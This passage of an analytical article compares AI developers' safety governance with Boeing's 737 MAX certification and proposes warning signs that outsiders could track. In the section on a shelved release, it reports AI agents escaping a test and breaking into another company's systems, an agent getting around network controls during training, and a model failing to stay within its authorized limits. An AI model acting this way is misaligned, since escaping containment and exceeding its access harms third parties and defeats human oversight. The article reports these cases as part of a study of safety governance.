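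Anthropic has promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to do the same. These evaluators will be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA if the developer pays them and can remove them, but more like FAA inspectors if somebody else pays them and they can publish without permission.

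Dissent inside a company is harder to observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had arguably made the strongest written commitments to letting staff speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that inviting criticism is enough. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the role as a formality. They think a company has to decide in advance which concerns will stop a project, so that staff don't have to win the argument each time. Boeing's delegates had no rule like that for their doubts about MCAS.

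### A dropped pledge and a shelved release

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Under the new policy, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic would no longer hold back alone just because it didn't yet know how to make a model safe.

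On the culture view, Anthropic's leaders may have come to believe that staying ahead of less careful competitors was itself a safety measure. Staff who shared that belief wouldn't see dropping the promise as a betrayal. Incentives explain the timing more easily, because competition was fierce and Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. On the structure view, the important fact is that Anthropic could remove the promise at all, whereas Boeing could lobby the FAA over its rules but couldn't rewrite them.

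OpenAI seemed to move in the opposite direction. In July some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training in August. In September it paused training of its latest models after an agent in a training run got around network controls, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

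The pause could show that people at OpenAI cared about safety more than critics thought, even though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several of the company's safety leaders had recently left. It could also have been good business, since another break-in might have brought lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI's governance structure deserves much of the credit if the board's safety committee ordered the pause, but if Altman made the decision alone, he could also reverse it without anyone else's approval.

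OpenAI's response still compares well with Boeing's after the Lion Air crash. OpenAI stopped after security failures, before anything on that scale had happened, whereas Boeing kept delivering the MAX and, within two months, authorized more share buybacks.

Neither decision shows which company is safer. Anthropic changed a promise about a situation that might never arise. Two months later it restricted access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's pause came after serious failures, so it shows only how the company behaved once the danger was public. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign and said developers' taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards is what matters, Axios reported. OpenAI's decision to resume will be the most informative, because the company may resume after fixing the problem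 or after a competitor's release.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that changes to a company's safety policy should follow new safety evidence if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. Anthropic's revision in February fits the pattern for drift, but the company raised money in March and September 2025 and in May 2026, so a policy change at almost any time would have fallen close to a funding round. Telling the two apart requires many revisions from several companies.

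### Differences that matter

Boeing had to meet a numerical standard for failures that could destroy an aircraft. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, so calling their tests "self-certification" overstates how rigorous the tests are. But a standard isn't enough to ensure safety. A draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the rules for certifying the MAX, and two of the planes still crashed.

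AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing took more than five years to take the MAX from launch to certification, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 within months of one another. Testers have less time with each model, and a deadline is always close. On the other hand, if a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw or correct it within hours, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. A quick response doesn't help if the model has already done the damage, or if customers have their own copies.

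Founders still control Anthropic, and Alphabet's founders still hold most of its votes, whereas Boeing's directors and executives together owned under 1% of the merged company. Founder control may protect a company's original culture less than the popular account of the merger implies. In that account, finance-minded outsiders changed Boeing's culture, but Condit and Muilenburg, who both led Boeing after the merger, had spent their careers there. Founders can also change their minds, and shareholders couldn't easily remove Anthropic's if they did.

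Founder control can also end. International Business Times reports that if the company holding the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share loses its power.

Unhappy AI researchers have more choices of employer than Boeing's engineers had in Seattle. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat" to products, and joined Anthropic. The threat of leaving gives researchers influence, but when they go, the company loses the people most likely to object, and those who remain may be more comfortable with its direction.

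The popular story of Boeing is also one of decline from a high standard, but AI developers are too young to have a comparable safety record. Anthropic, for example, began in 2021. It may be more useful to ask what habits its employees are forming now than to ask whether it has lost its safety culture, since the second question assumes that it had a settled one.

### Signs an outsider could track

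Boeing's history suggests several warning signs that people can spot without knowing what executives believe. *The leaders behind the fall of Boeing* (WBUR, 2024) reports that Boeing gave up on a new aircraft three months after American Airlines called about Airbus. If an AI developer changes its safety policy that quickly after a competitor's success, the change deserves a close look.

| What to track | Warning sign | Boeing finding behind it |
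|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Rules loosen soon after a competitor's release | Boeing chose the MAX three months after American's call |
| Late changes to a model | The developer doesn't repeat its safety tests | Boeing expanded MCAS without repeating its failure analysis |
| Release decisions | One person answers for both safety and the launch date | Teal held two such jobs on the MAX |
| Executive pay | Safety decides only a few percent of a bonus | Product safety made up about 4% of Boeing's 2022 awards |
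| Spending commitments | Bills due within a year exceed cash | The Southwest contract made caution expensive in advance |
| Outside evaluators | They need the developer's permission to publish | Boeing's FAA delegates had no route for taking design doubts to the agency's engineers |
| Repeated incidents | The same failure returns after new written instructions | Boeing sent twelve alerts about removing parts in four years |
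| Safety staff | Senior people leave and their teams lose influence | Boeing's human factors specialists lost influence through reorganization and downsizing |
| Internal dissent | The company publishes morale scores but not what happened to complaints | In 2016, 29% of surveyed delegates feared consequences for reporting pressure |

Outsiders can already follow the policies, since developers publish them and old versions are easy to compare. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will have to report its top executives' pay every year. Alphabet also does this, but its figures need not show how Google DeepMind's managers earn their bonuses. OpenAI did not have to report executive pay while it was private.

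The number of safety staff is of limited use as a measure of safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a small number for such a large industry, but Boeing had roughly 1,500 FAA delegates who didn't stop MCAS, and their authority and independence mattered more than their number.

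The FAA's trial of alternating weeks with Boeing suggests a better way to check a developer's evaluations. A developer and an outside group could test the same model separately and, unlike the FAA, publish how many problems each found. If the developer consistently found fewer, that would suggest its testers were too lenient.

Dissent is the hardest sign to track from outside and probably the most valuable. Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA's expert panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety, but few outsiders can interview a company's staff as the panel did. Independent researchers could at least survey AI developers' employees about what happened when they raised a safety concern. Like Grunberg's first survey at Boeing, such a survey would be most useful before a major change. At Anthropic, that would mean before mid-May 2027, when many employees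 become free to sell their shares.
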